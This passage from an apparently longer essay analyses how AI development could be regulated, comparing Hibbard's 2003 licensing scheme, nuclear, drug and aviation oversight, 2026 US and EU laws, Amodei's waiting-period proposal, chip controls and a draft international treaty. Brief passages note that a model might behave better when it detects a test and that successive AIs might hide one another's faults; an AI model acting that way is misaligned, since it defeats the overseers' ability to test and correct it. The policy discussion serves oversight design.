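Hibbard's draft included two ways to enforce the rule at home, as well as chip controls and a treaty to catch projects outside the scheme. In the strict version, only the government could build non-exempt learning machines above the limit. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which employed private contractors and developed two bomb designs. The government project's huge resources would attract talented people who might otherwise work for outlaws. He could easily imagine a budget on the scale of federal spending, then $2.3 trillion a year.

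A government that builds the AI also has a reason to approve it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974, partly because critics thought the commission favored promotion over regulation. Under Hibbard's proposal, the National Academies would have reviewed the AI designs, but to reject one they would have had to tell the government to stop the most expensive project in its history.

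Under the looser version, private projects would be licensed, inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would bear the burden of proof. Elsewhere in the debate, Hibbard suggested that the people who teach a young AI be screened in the same way as people who control major weapons.

That burden is the best part of the scheme because it determines what happens when nobody is sure. Suppose labs propose 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. Examiners correctly identify 36 as safe and four as dangerous, but are unsure about the other 60, six of which are dangerous. If the labs have to prove safety, the 36 cleared models go ahead and no dangerous ones do, but 54 safe ones have to wait for better evidence. If the examiners have to prove danger, all 90 safe models go ahead, along with six dangerous ones. The second rule might be reasonable for kitchen appliances, but not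 for launches that people can't reverse.

Even when the rules require an operator to prove that its plant is safe, a regulator can in practice wait for proof of danger. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but let its owner run it until February. Workers soon discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The commission's inspector general found that the staff had, in effect, demanded absolute proof of a problem before ordering a shutdown.

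This example qualifies Hibbard's main reply to Yudkowsky. In a message that Hibbard preserved, Yudkowsky denied that government workers could tell from an AI's design whether it was safe. Hibbard answered that we expect them to do this for nuclear plants. But engineers can calculate fairly well what a reactor will do if a pipe breaks, and nobody can do the same for an AI that is about to rewrite itself. AI examiners would have to rely much more on watching, testing and waiting.

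### Six powers

An oversight body would need the power to require labs to report what they are doing, to inspect them, to test their systems, to delay a launch, to forbid one, and to punish people who disobey. American regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants already have versions of all six powers.

An oversight body would need the power to make labs notify it before a launch, or it may learn of one only from the news. In 1960 an American distributor applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The Food and Drug Administration never approved the application, but at the time a company could give patients an unapproved drug as an experiment without informing the agency. The distributor supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to roughly 20,000 patients, and at least 17 American children were born with defects. Drug companies now have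 to file their plans with the agency before the first trial on people. A lab's use of a new model in its own research resembles those early trials, because the model can cause harm before anyone applies for approval to release it.

A lab might report only what makes it look good, so the body also needs the power to inspect labs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, where they can walk around and read the records. Inspectors at an AI lab could examine the logs to find out how much of the research people really supervised.

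Inspectors who can't run their own tests have to rely on the ones the lab chooses. The Federal Aviation Administration's pilots fly new types of aircraft before the agency certifies them, and in 2020 its head flew the Boeing 737 MAX before letting it return to service. AI inspectors would need enough computing power and access to the model to run their own experiments, preferably including access to versions without the usual safeguards. They would also have to consider that a model might behave better when it detects a test.

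An oversight body would need the power to delay a launch, because testing is pointless if the lab can launch before the tests finish. A drug trial normally can't begin until 30 days after the company files its plans, and the Food and Drug Administration can extend the wait by imposing a hold.

What happens when a delay ends also matters. In 1960 the law gave the agency 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could sell it. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer handling the sedative thalidomide, kept ruling that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors abroad had connected thalidomide to birth defects. Kelsey kept the drug off the American market, but the rule was a bad one, because a less stubborn official could have let the deadline pass.

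A body that can only delay will eventually have to let a determined lab go ahead, so it also needs the power to forbid. Regulators use this power at different stages. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, but only after two crashes. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. If a launch might be irreversible, the oversight body should likewise forbid it until the lab has shown that it is safe.

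Finally, labs may ignore orders if the penalties are small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined Davis-Besse's owner $5.45 million, a record for the agency but a small sum for a large electricity company. If a lab expects to gain $100 million by skipping a review and has a one in five chance of being caught, a fine below $500 million won't deter it. *Slow-fast singularity*, a 2008 post on SL4, predicted that AIs would drift away from legal requirements if profits were huge and penalties mild or intermittent, and that the law would then come under pressure to change.

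A launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to enforce a penalty, so penalties have to apply to earlier offences, such as hiding a model, lying to an inspector or using a new system before the body has approved it. Suspending a lab's licence to train models would probably deter it more than most fines.

### What the law allows in December 2026

American states have mostly given officials the right to receive information from AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit severe risks.

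California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks they see in using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the threshold. The law doesn't let any official delay or forbid a launch.

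New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, creates a new state office to oversee them, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban is not in the final law.

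*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* concludes that rules of this kind can't do much about the risk that an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, though they may help a little. That seems right, but a stronger regulator would need the same reports, and would be easier to build if labs already had to file them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any other existing law. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the company learns that it will. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. But these rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market. A lab that kept its best model in California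 and used it only to build the next one might never be covered.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

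Congress then slowed down. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to propose an AI kill switch and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but neither proposal had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

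*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals made by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table lists them alongside the existing laws and a plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

| Law or proposal | Who tests the model | What the government could stop | Status on 5 December 2026 |
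|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | A model on the European market | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nothing | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Nothing | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A dangerous model | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Any advanced model, since release requires approval | Not passed |
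| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | A dangerous model, or growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Risky training, or early use of a much stronger model to build the next | Published on 30 November |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the system for drugs, but it controls the release of a model, and a launch might happen before release. The SAFE AI Act addresses this problem by having evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers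 liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

They consider its timing the biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill had become law on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. In the earlier example of a lab that automates four more percentage points of its research each month, AI would have taken over all the research by March.

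The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for a strong law. Democrats won both houses and take control in January. Any bills the old Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. But President Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so Republican support matters. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

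The administration already exercises some of these powers without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to approving models before release. A White House group called the SI Force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Acting without a statute is quicker than legislating, but the president can abandon the approach at any time, and a company that refused to cooperate might argue in court that no law required it to do so.

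### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) focuses on the point when a lab starts using a new model to develop its successor. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He opposes a general pause but wants laws based on five principles. The headings in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, list these as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace development overall.

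The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the postponement. The gap between 14 and 60 days shows why Amodei wants a law, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

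A fixed wait slows development by a larger factor as research speeds up. If a lab takes four months to build each model and can't start the next until a 90-day wait ends, each generation takes about seven months instead of four. If AI later cuts the building time to ten days, each generation takes 100 days instead of ten. However fast the research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

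The longer wait also leaves time for a serious examination. METR's small team needed eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Finding out whether a model is dangerous is a different job, but outsiders probably couldn't do it properly in two weeks.

The wait limits how often a lab can take a step, but not how large the step is. A lab could also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. If "much stronger" means 20 percent better on some index, four successive improvements of 10 percent each would make a model 46 percent better without triggering the rule. Comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would close this loophole.

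The law would also have to settle what happens if the 60 or 90 days end without a decision. If the lab may proceed unless an official objects, the public depends on someone like Kelsey being in the post. Requiring the body's approval is safer, because an understaffed regulator can't let a dangerous model through by inaction, and it fits Hibbard's burden of proof. The 60 or 90 days would then be a minimum, and the law would need to set a deadline for giving reasons so that officials can't delay an application indefinitely.

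### Laws that the labs help write

Amodei's role in designing these rules raises a worry about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The 2008 SL4 post predicted that rich AI companies would distort legislation in their favour.

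In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Amodei's November plan goes further than this criticism would suggest, but endorsing a strong principle in an essay is easier than endorsing it in a bill.

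A company's support for a rule doesn't make the rule bad, but lawmakers can ask whom it would hurt. A licensing system that costs each company $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $20 billion and 20 percent from one with $100 million, so large labs might welcome it. A revenue threshold like California's removes most of the large labs' advantage. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would hold back the leading lab, so it would be odd for that lab to request one out of self-interest alone.

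The safest arrangement is for labs to give evidence about the rules and for others to write them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits, because companies choose what to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

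### Examiners who know less than the lab

Yudkowsky's doubts about official competence are still the most serious objection. Hibbard replied by pointing to the talent on the Manhattan Project. He added that the designers would have to satisfy the regulators, so the regulators wouldn't need to work everything out for themselves. He also anticipated the objection that AIs could then never become too intelligent for human examiners to understand, and answered that safe AIs could design and check more intelligent ones. This assumes that the examiners judged the first AI correctly, and that the later ones don't share its faults or hide one another's faults.

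Ginns and colleagues point out that oversight in nuclear power, aviation and finance assumes that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold somebody responsible. Self-improving AI threatens all three assumptions. A waiting period helps people keep up and a licence can name a responsible person, but neither makes the system easier to understand.

Money and staff may matter as much as cleverness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposal's approval requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so the agency would have to keep pace with every leading release. The proposal relies on private assessors, who would have to build an industry from scratch. The Institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading labs. If each lab produced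 three major models a year and each model took a team eleven weeks to examine, the government would need at least four teams working almost continuously. A wealthy country could easily afford that, but it would have to persuade enough experts to turn down the labs' salaries.

### The cost of waiting

Regulation also delays benefits. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about compliance costs. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he argues that a patchwork of different rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and calls for a single federal law that overrides the states. This is a good reason to have one strong regulator, but a poor one for replacing state laws with a weaker federal law, because companies would then have uniform but inadequate rules.

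The greater harm is that people may die while they wait for cures. About 62 million people die each year, or about 15 million in 90 days. Even if a launch would have saved all of them, a 90-day wait would be justified if it reduced the chance of the launch killing all 8.2 billion people alive by 0.2 percentage points. The harm adds up over repeated waits, so each one needs its own justification. But Amodei's version would do much less harm, because hospitals could use a new model while the lab waited to use it to work on the next one.

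The harder problem is that oversight delays the people who obey it. Well before 2026, academic writers disagreed about how to deal with this. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, counted regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term. *Regulation and AI risk* describes a proposal for boards like those that review medical experiments at universities. It also reports McGinnis's 2010 argument that governments should fund safe projects instead of regulating, partly because nations might race one another. Kaushal and Nolan warned in 2015 that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade them.

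Hibbard thought evaders would lose more time than they gained, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections while the government put enormous resources into the legal projects. Whether a regulation passes Yudkowsky's test can depend on whether Hibbard was right. Suppose a lab's AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a compulsory review would cut that to about 13 percent by catching and fixing a third of the fatal flaws. A reckless rival's AI has a 60 percent chance. If the rival would have had no chance of launching first without the review, and the review gives it more than about a 14 percent chance, the review makes extinction more likely.

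## Enforcement against secret projects and other countries

Whether a reckless rival gets that 14 percent chance depends on whether the law applies to it and how well it can hide from the law. In his message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard himself listed the objection that regulation would hinder the projects that cooperated, so an unsafe project that ignored the rules would reach the Singularity first.

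He answered that hiding is a bigger handicap than inspection, assuming that the government would enforce the rules aggressively. Big companies and government agencies would then cooperate, and the outlaws would have to compete against projects backed by nearly everybody else's money.

This is fairly convincing about companies. A firm that secretly ran 50,000 AI chips would have to account for the electricity they used. It is much less convincing about governments, because a government with a secret project also controls the police who would look for it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people on an illegal weapons programme. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected in 1989.

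In the same message, Hibbard also argued that a ban on AI could never work, because it would be technically impossible to stop people from building outlaw AIs as the technology matured. But the same outlaws would exist under his licences. The best reply on his behalf is that licensed projects can stay ahead of the outlaws, whereas a ban would stop everyone except the outlaws. Three days later he wrote that enforcement would be necessary only until the Singularity, when it would become the AI's problem. His scheme therefore doesn't have to catch every hidden project, only slow them down until a safe project wins. That is easier than enforcing a long pause, but it also means his guardians couldn't keep refusing launches for very long.

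### Chips that need a certificate

Hibbard wanted to build enforcement into chips because they are used everywhere but made in relatively few factories. Every powerful chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, and would then stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He took the idea from TCPA, an industry plan he opposed, which he understood as a way to build copyright protection into every chip.

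The rule would have covered chips that performed more than 10¹¹ or 10¹² operations per second, a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of his limit for a whole machine. He also suggested banning the open sale of such chips, so that only inspected computer centres could have them. He thought 10¹² would be plenty for pictures and sound at home. Many phones now exceed that, so this limit is as outdated as the one for whole machines.

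The idea of building controls into chips has held up better, but it is still only a design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider the security of current chips too weak to rely on. They expect that controls able to withstand a government trying to break them in secret would take two to five years to develop, and perhaps another one or two to fit to existing chips.

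Checking where a chip is has proved easier than checking what it is doing. By December 2025, Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, though installing it was optional for customers. The software would help an official discover that a chip sold to Malaysia was in Shenzhen, but not whether the chip was training a model or answering questions.

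Until chips can do this, people would have to inspect the data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest stationing inspectors there, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring the power supply, and rerunning some of the declared work to see if the results match. Inspectors could also insist on slow cables between the chips, since training a model requires much faster connections than running one. No international body inspects AI data centres in this way.

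Inspectors first have to find the sites where the chips are kept. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules again just before a summit in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers still took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. But the supply is unusually easy to watch at its source, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced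 logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print them.

Export law can also stop a finished model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. The American government can therefore already halt a domestic lab's model at short notice. It did so with few published rules, so the case is weaker evidence that it would use this power well.

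### Informers

Hibbard expected informers to expose whatever the chips didn't. It is hard to build an AI without many people knowing something about it, and he thought outlaws would take bribes, quarrel and turn one another in. This would work only if the police were neither corrupt nor lazy, which was one reason he wanted a strong public movement behind them.

A secret project is more likely to be exposed by an informer if it involves more people. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of informing in any year. With 300 people, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will inform within a year. With five people, the chance is about 5 percent. Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred researchers are critical to building the most advanced models, which is enough for informers to be useful. But a lab that automates its research needs fewer people, and an AI that replaces them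 may not report the project.

Laws have begun to protect AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and the EU extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act. Neither would do much to protect an engineer in a secret government laboratory. The draft treaty would require its members to offer such whistleblowers asylum, safe travel documents and protection for their families. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

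| Hibbard's tool in 2003 | Closest equivalent in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that stop without a certificate | Controls on the chip that check what it is doing | Design only |
| | Software that indicates where a chip is | Built, but optional |
| Inspection of large computer centres | International inspectors in AI data centres | Design only |
| Limits on chip sales | American export controls | In force, with smuggling |
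| Informers | Legal protection for whistle-blowers | In force in California and the EU |
| | Asylum for foreign whistle-blowers | Design only |

### Hibbard's wild cards

Hibbard listed three "wild cards" that could defeat his plan. One was Novamente reaching human-level intelligence on a very modest computer. Another was a new technology, such as quantum computing, that let anybody with $100 million build a machine capable of 10³⁰ operations per second. The third was Saddam Hussein using four truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers, and starting an unsafe Singularity in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

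The joke about the consoles points to a real gap. A PlayStation 2 could perform about 6 × 10⁹ operations per second, so a million of them would have exceeded Hibbard's limit sixfold, yet each was far too weak to need a certificate. The consoles would have worked together badly over ordinary network cables, and that difficulty is still the main protection against training a large model on scattered hardware. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into making such training work better.

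All three wild cards reduce the amount of conspicuous hardware that a launch requires, and ordinary progress does the same more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four. A secret project that needed a conspicuous data centre in 2026 could fit its hardware in a large cupboard in 2031. Chip controls can therefore delay secret projects, but they can't work for ever unless governments also stop people from discovering better methods. Otherwise somebody would have to watch everyone, the job Goertzel wanted to give an AI Steward.

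### What a wait of 60 to 90 days buys

Hibbard called it "a disturbing problem" that some countries might not regulate AI at all. He hoped the problem would shrink because he saw non-democracies gradually disappearing and democracies learning to work together. He also thought democracies' greater wealth might let them create a safe Singularity before anyone else could create an unsafe one. His political forecast has done badly. Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, recorded a decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024.

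The richer countries have a lead, but it may be short if the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is only about three months behind the best closed model. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law can't make their developers wait.

Suppose also that the leading American lab must wait before using each new model to build the next one, and that each wait delays its work by the full period. After one 60-day wait, the lab has 30 days of its 90-day lead left, and after two it is a month behind. One 90-day wait uses up the whole lead. The lab could go through six 14-day waits, the length Anthropic adopted voluntarily, before losing its lead.

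A domestic wait would still be useful. Each American lab's closest rivals are mostly other American labs, and the law would delay them all. The first wait would also give examiners two or three months to study what a new model can do before people everywhere can download a similar one. If the examiners found that it could break into power stations, for example, the power companies would have some warning.

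But the wait can increase the risk if a reckless rival doesn't have to observe it. In the earlier example, a lab's AI had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a review cut this to about 13 percent, and the rival's AI had a 60 percent chance. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be ready on any day in the next 180, which puts it 90 days behind on average. A 60-day review then gives it a one in three chance of launching first, and the total risk rises from 20 to 29 percent. A 90-day review raises it to 37 percent. Any review longer than about 26 days leaves the total risk higher than it would be with no review. If the rival has to wait too, so that the lab still launches first, the risk falls to about 13 percent.

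These numbers may overstate the risk. The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they release, so their real lead may be longer than three months. If the rival's date could fall anywhere in the next 360 days, a 60-day review would raise the risk only from 20 to 21 percent. Followers also learn by copying leaders, so slowing the leader may slow them too. A lab that can't yet use its new model for research can keep using the old one.

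However, a gap in months is a poor guide to the gap in ability once research speeds up. If the rival has also automated its research, it may get a long way ahead in 90 days. This is one reason even people who want to slow down are reluctant to do so alone. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers. A wait is worth much more if the Chinese labs also observe it, and they will do so only if their government makes them.

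### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under international control while one country was ahead. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten the world's security, starting with mining. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and do research so that it understood the technology at least as well as anyone who might misuse it.

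Baruch also wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each block a decision at the UN Security Council, and Baruch's rule would have required them to give up this power in cases of atomic violations.

The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to letting inspectors roam its territory. It also objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until they were satisfied that the system worked, while everyone else opened their mines and laboratories. The Soviets proposed banning the weapons and destroying the existing ones first, then discussing inspection. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet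 agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The quarrel over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed, because a vote to punish the Soviet Union would have meant war under any voting rules. The order in which each side had to act is the better lesson for AI. If the United States asked China to admit inspectors while American labs went on training larger models, the Chinese government would have the same reason to refuse that Stalin had. An agreement would have to restrain both countries at the same time.

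### What the IAEA can do

Hibbard wanted treaties to forbid military use of learning machines above his limit, and international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to coordinate regulation and inspection. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has much less power than Baruch's authority would have had. It doesn't own the mines or reactors that could tempt anyone to build a bomb. Its main policing job is to check that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from peaceful uses.

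Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But its inspectors mostly see what governments declare. Before 1991 they regularly checked nuclear material at Tuwaitha in Iraq, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly on the same site. Stronger rules followed in 1997, letting inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept them.

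The International Atomic Energy Agency can't force a country to admit its inspectors, and its heaviest sanction is to report the country to the UN Security Council. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, but the country still went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

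This record is better than it sounds for nuclear weapons, because the inspectors gave warning and the world survived one more nuclear state. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. A similar record with self-improving AI could be fatal, because an AI lab might go from its first refusal to a launch in weeks, whereas thirteen years passed between North Korea's refusal and its test. If Yudkowsky was right about the danger, a single launch anywhere would be fatal.

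### One state, a coalition or everybody

An international body for AI could answer to one leading state, to a coalition, or to every country. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that three AI leaders, including Amodei, want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. This would be the quickest option, because the United States has the strongest labs and could start with its own companies, then refuse chips to foreigners who ignored the rules. But it couldn't send inspectors to China, and about 96 percent of the world's people would have no vote on the terms.

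A coalition can start without waiting for the most reluctant countries. On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). They agreed to develop common methods for testing advanced models and to publish the findings that aren't sensitive. Although neither the United States nor China signed, the group includes the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped exports of these machines, it could hold back new chip factories anywhere, though this wouldn't affect the chips that labs already have.

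A body of all states would have the best claim to speak for the people a launch might kill. In July the UN brought together its 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of a global dialogue on AI (Brookings, 2026). But if every member must agree to a rule, the least worried government decides how strict it is, and if a majority is enough, the countries with the largest AI projects can refuse to take part.

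Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain around six months by pausing alone, before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect that an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. The six-month estimate dates from 2025 and may no longer hold, but it still seems right that China's participation adds the most time and that everyone else's becomes important later, as the hardware requirements fall.

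### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty

The draft treaty comes from the institute that Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 to build a seed AI. The treaty would now forbid everyone to build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. In his early plan, Yudkowsky wanted supporters to be ready to evade regulations on AI development, whereas evading the treaty's restrictions could lead to the bombing of a data centre.

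Any country could join the draft treaty, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would propose limits and run inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The Council could admit more members, but it could also amend the treaty without asking the other parties. This gives the draft a realistic chance of suiting the two governments that matter most, but it lets countries with about a fifth of the world's people decide for the rest.

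The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could veto a medium-sized experiment in any member country. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also prohibit some research, including research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, because of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

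Scher and colleagues focused these limits on training because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is already out of date, since a year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would also have to restrict how people use finished models, which the drafters warned would be harder to verify and more invasive. Governments can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

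A more basic weakness is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council, on which both countries sit, must first approve the inspection by consensus. If American intelligence found a secret data centre in Sichuan, China could block the inspection, and then block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch's rule against vetoes was meant to prevent this. The draft compensates by letting the two countries spy on each other with satellites and other means, and by forbidding them to interfere with each other's spying.

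The penalties begin with sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, or there isn't time for them, a member could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, including by military force and in countries that never signed. That member would have to publish its reasons, stop once the danger had passed, and take no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, the airstrikes on its nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a Chinese or American data centre would be much less believable, and much more dangerous to carry out. Hibbard worried in 2003 that frightened governments might end up in a "national security war over AI". The treaty's promise not to retaliate is probably the first part a country under attack would ignore.

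| Body | Who could block action against a cheat | What inspectors could enter | The heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority (proposed in 1946) | No single country | Any atomic site | Punishment of the country, possibly by war |
| IAEA | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Declared sites, and others if the host cooperates | A report to the Security Council |
| Draft AI treaty (2025) | The United States or China, but members could still act alone | Declared data centres, and suspicious sites if the Council agrees | Military attack on the hardware |

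The draft avoids Baruch's sequencing mistake, since both leading countries would stop training and declare their chips at the same time. It acknowledges that the political will for the whole treaty doesn't exist, and suggests building up to it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures. The plan is best read as a description of what a reliable ban would require. People who find those requirements too demanding need either a way to make them easier to meet, such as better chip controls, or a reason to think that a ban with gaps would be good enough.

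### Statements and summits in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, who later disagreed about the perplexity limit. Their explanation is close to the secret-project objection. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means for a coordinated slowdown. Fortune called the letter careful and slightly vague. It asks for the ability to slow down without asking for a slowdown, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

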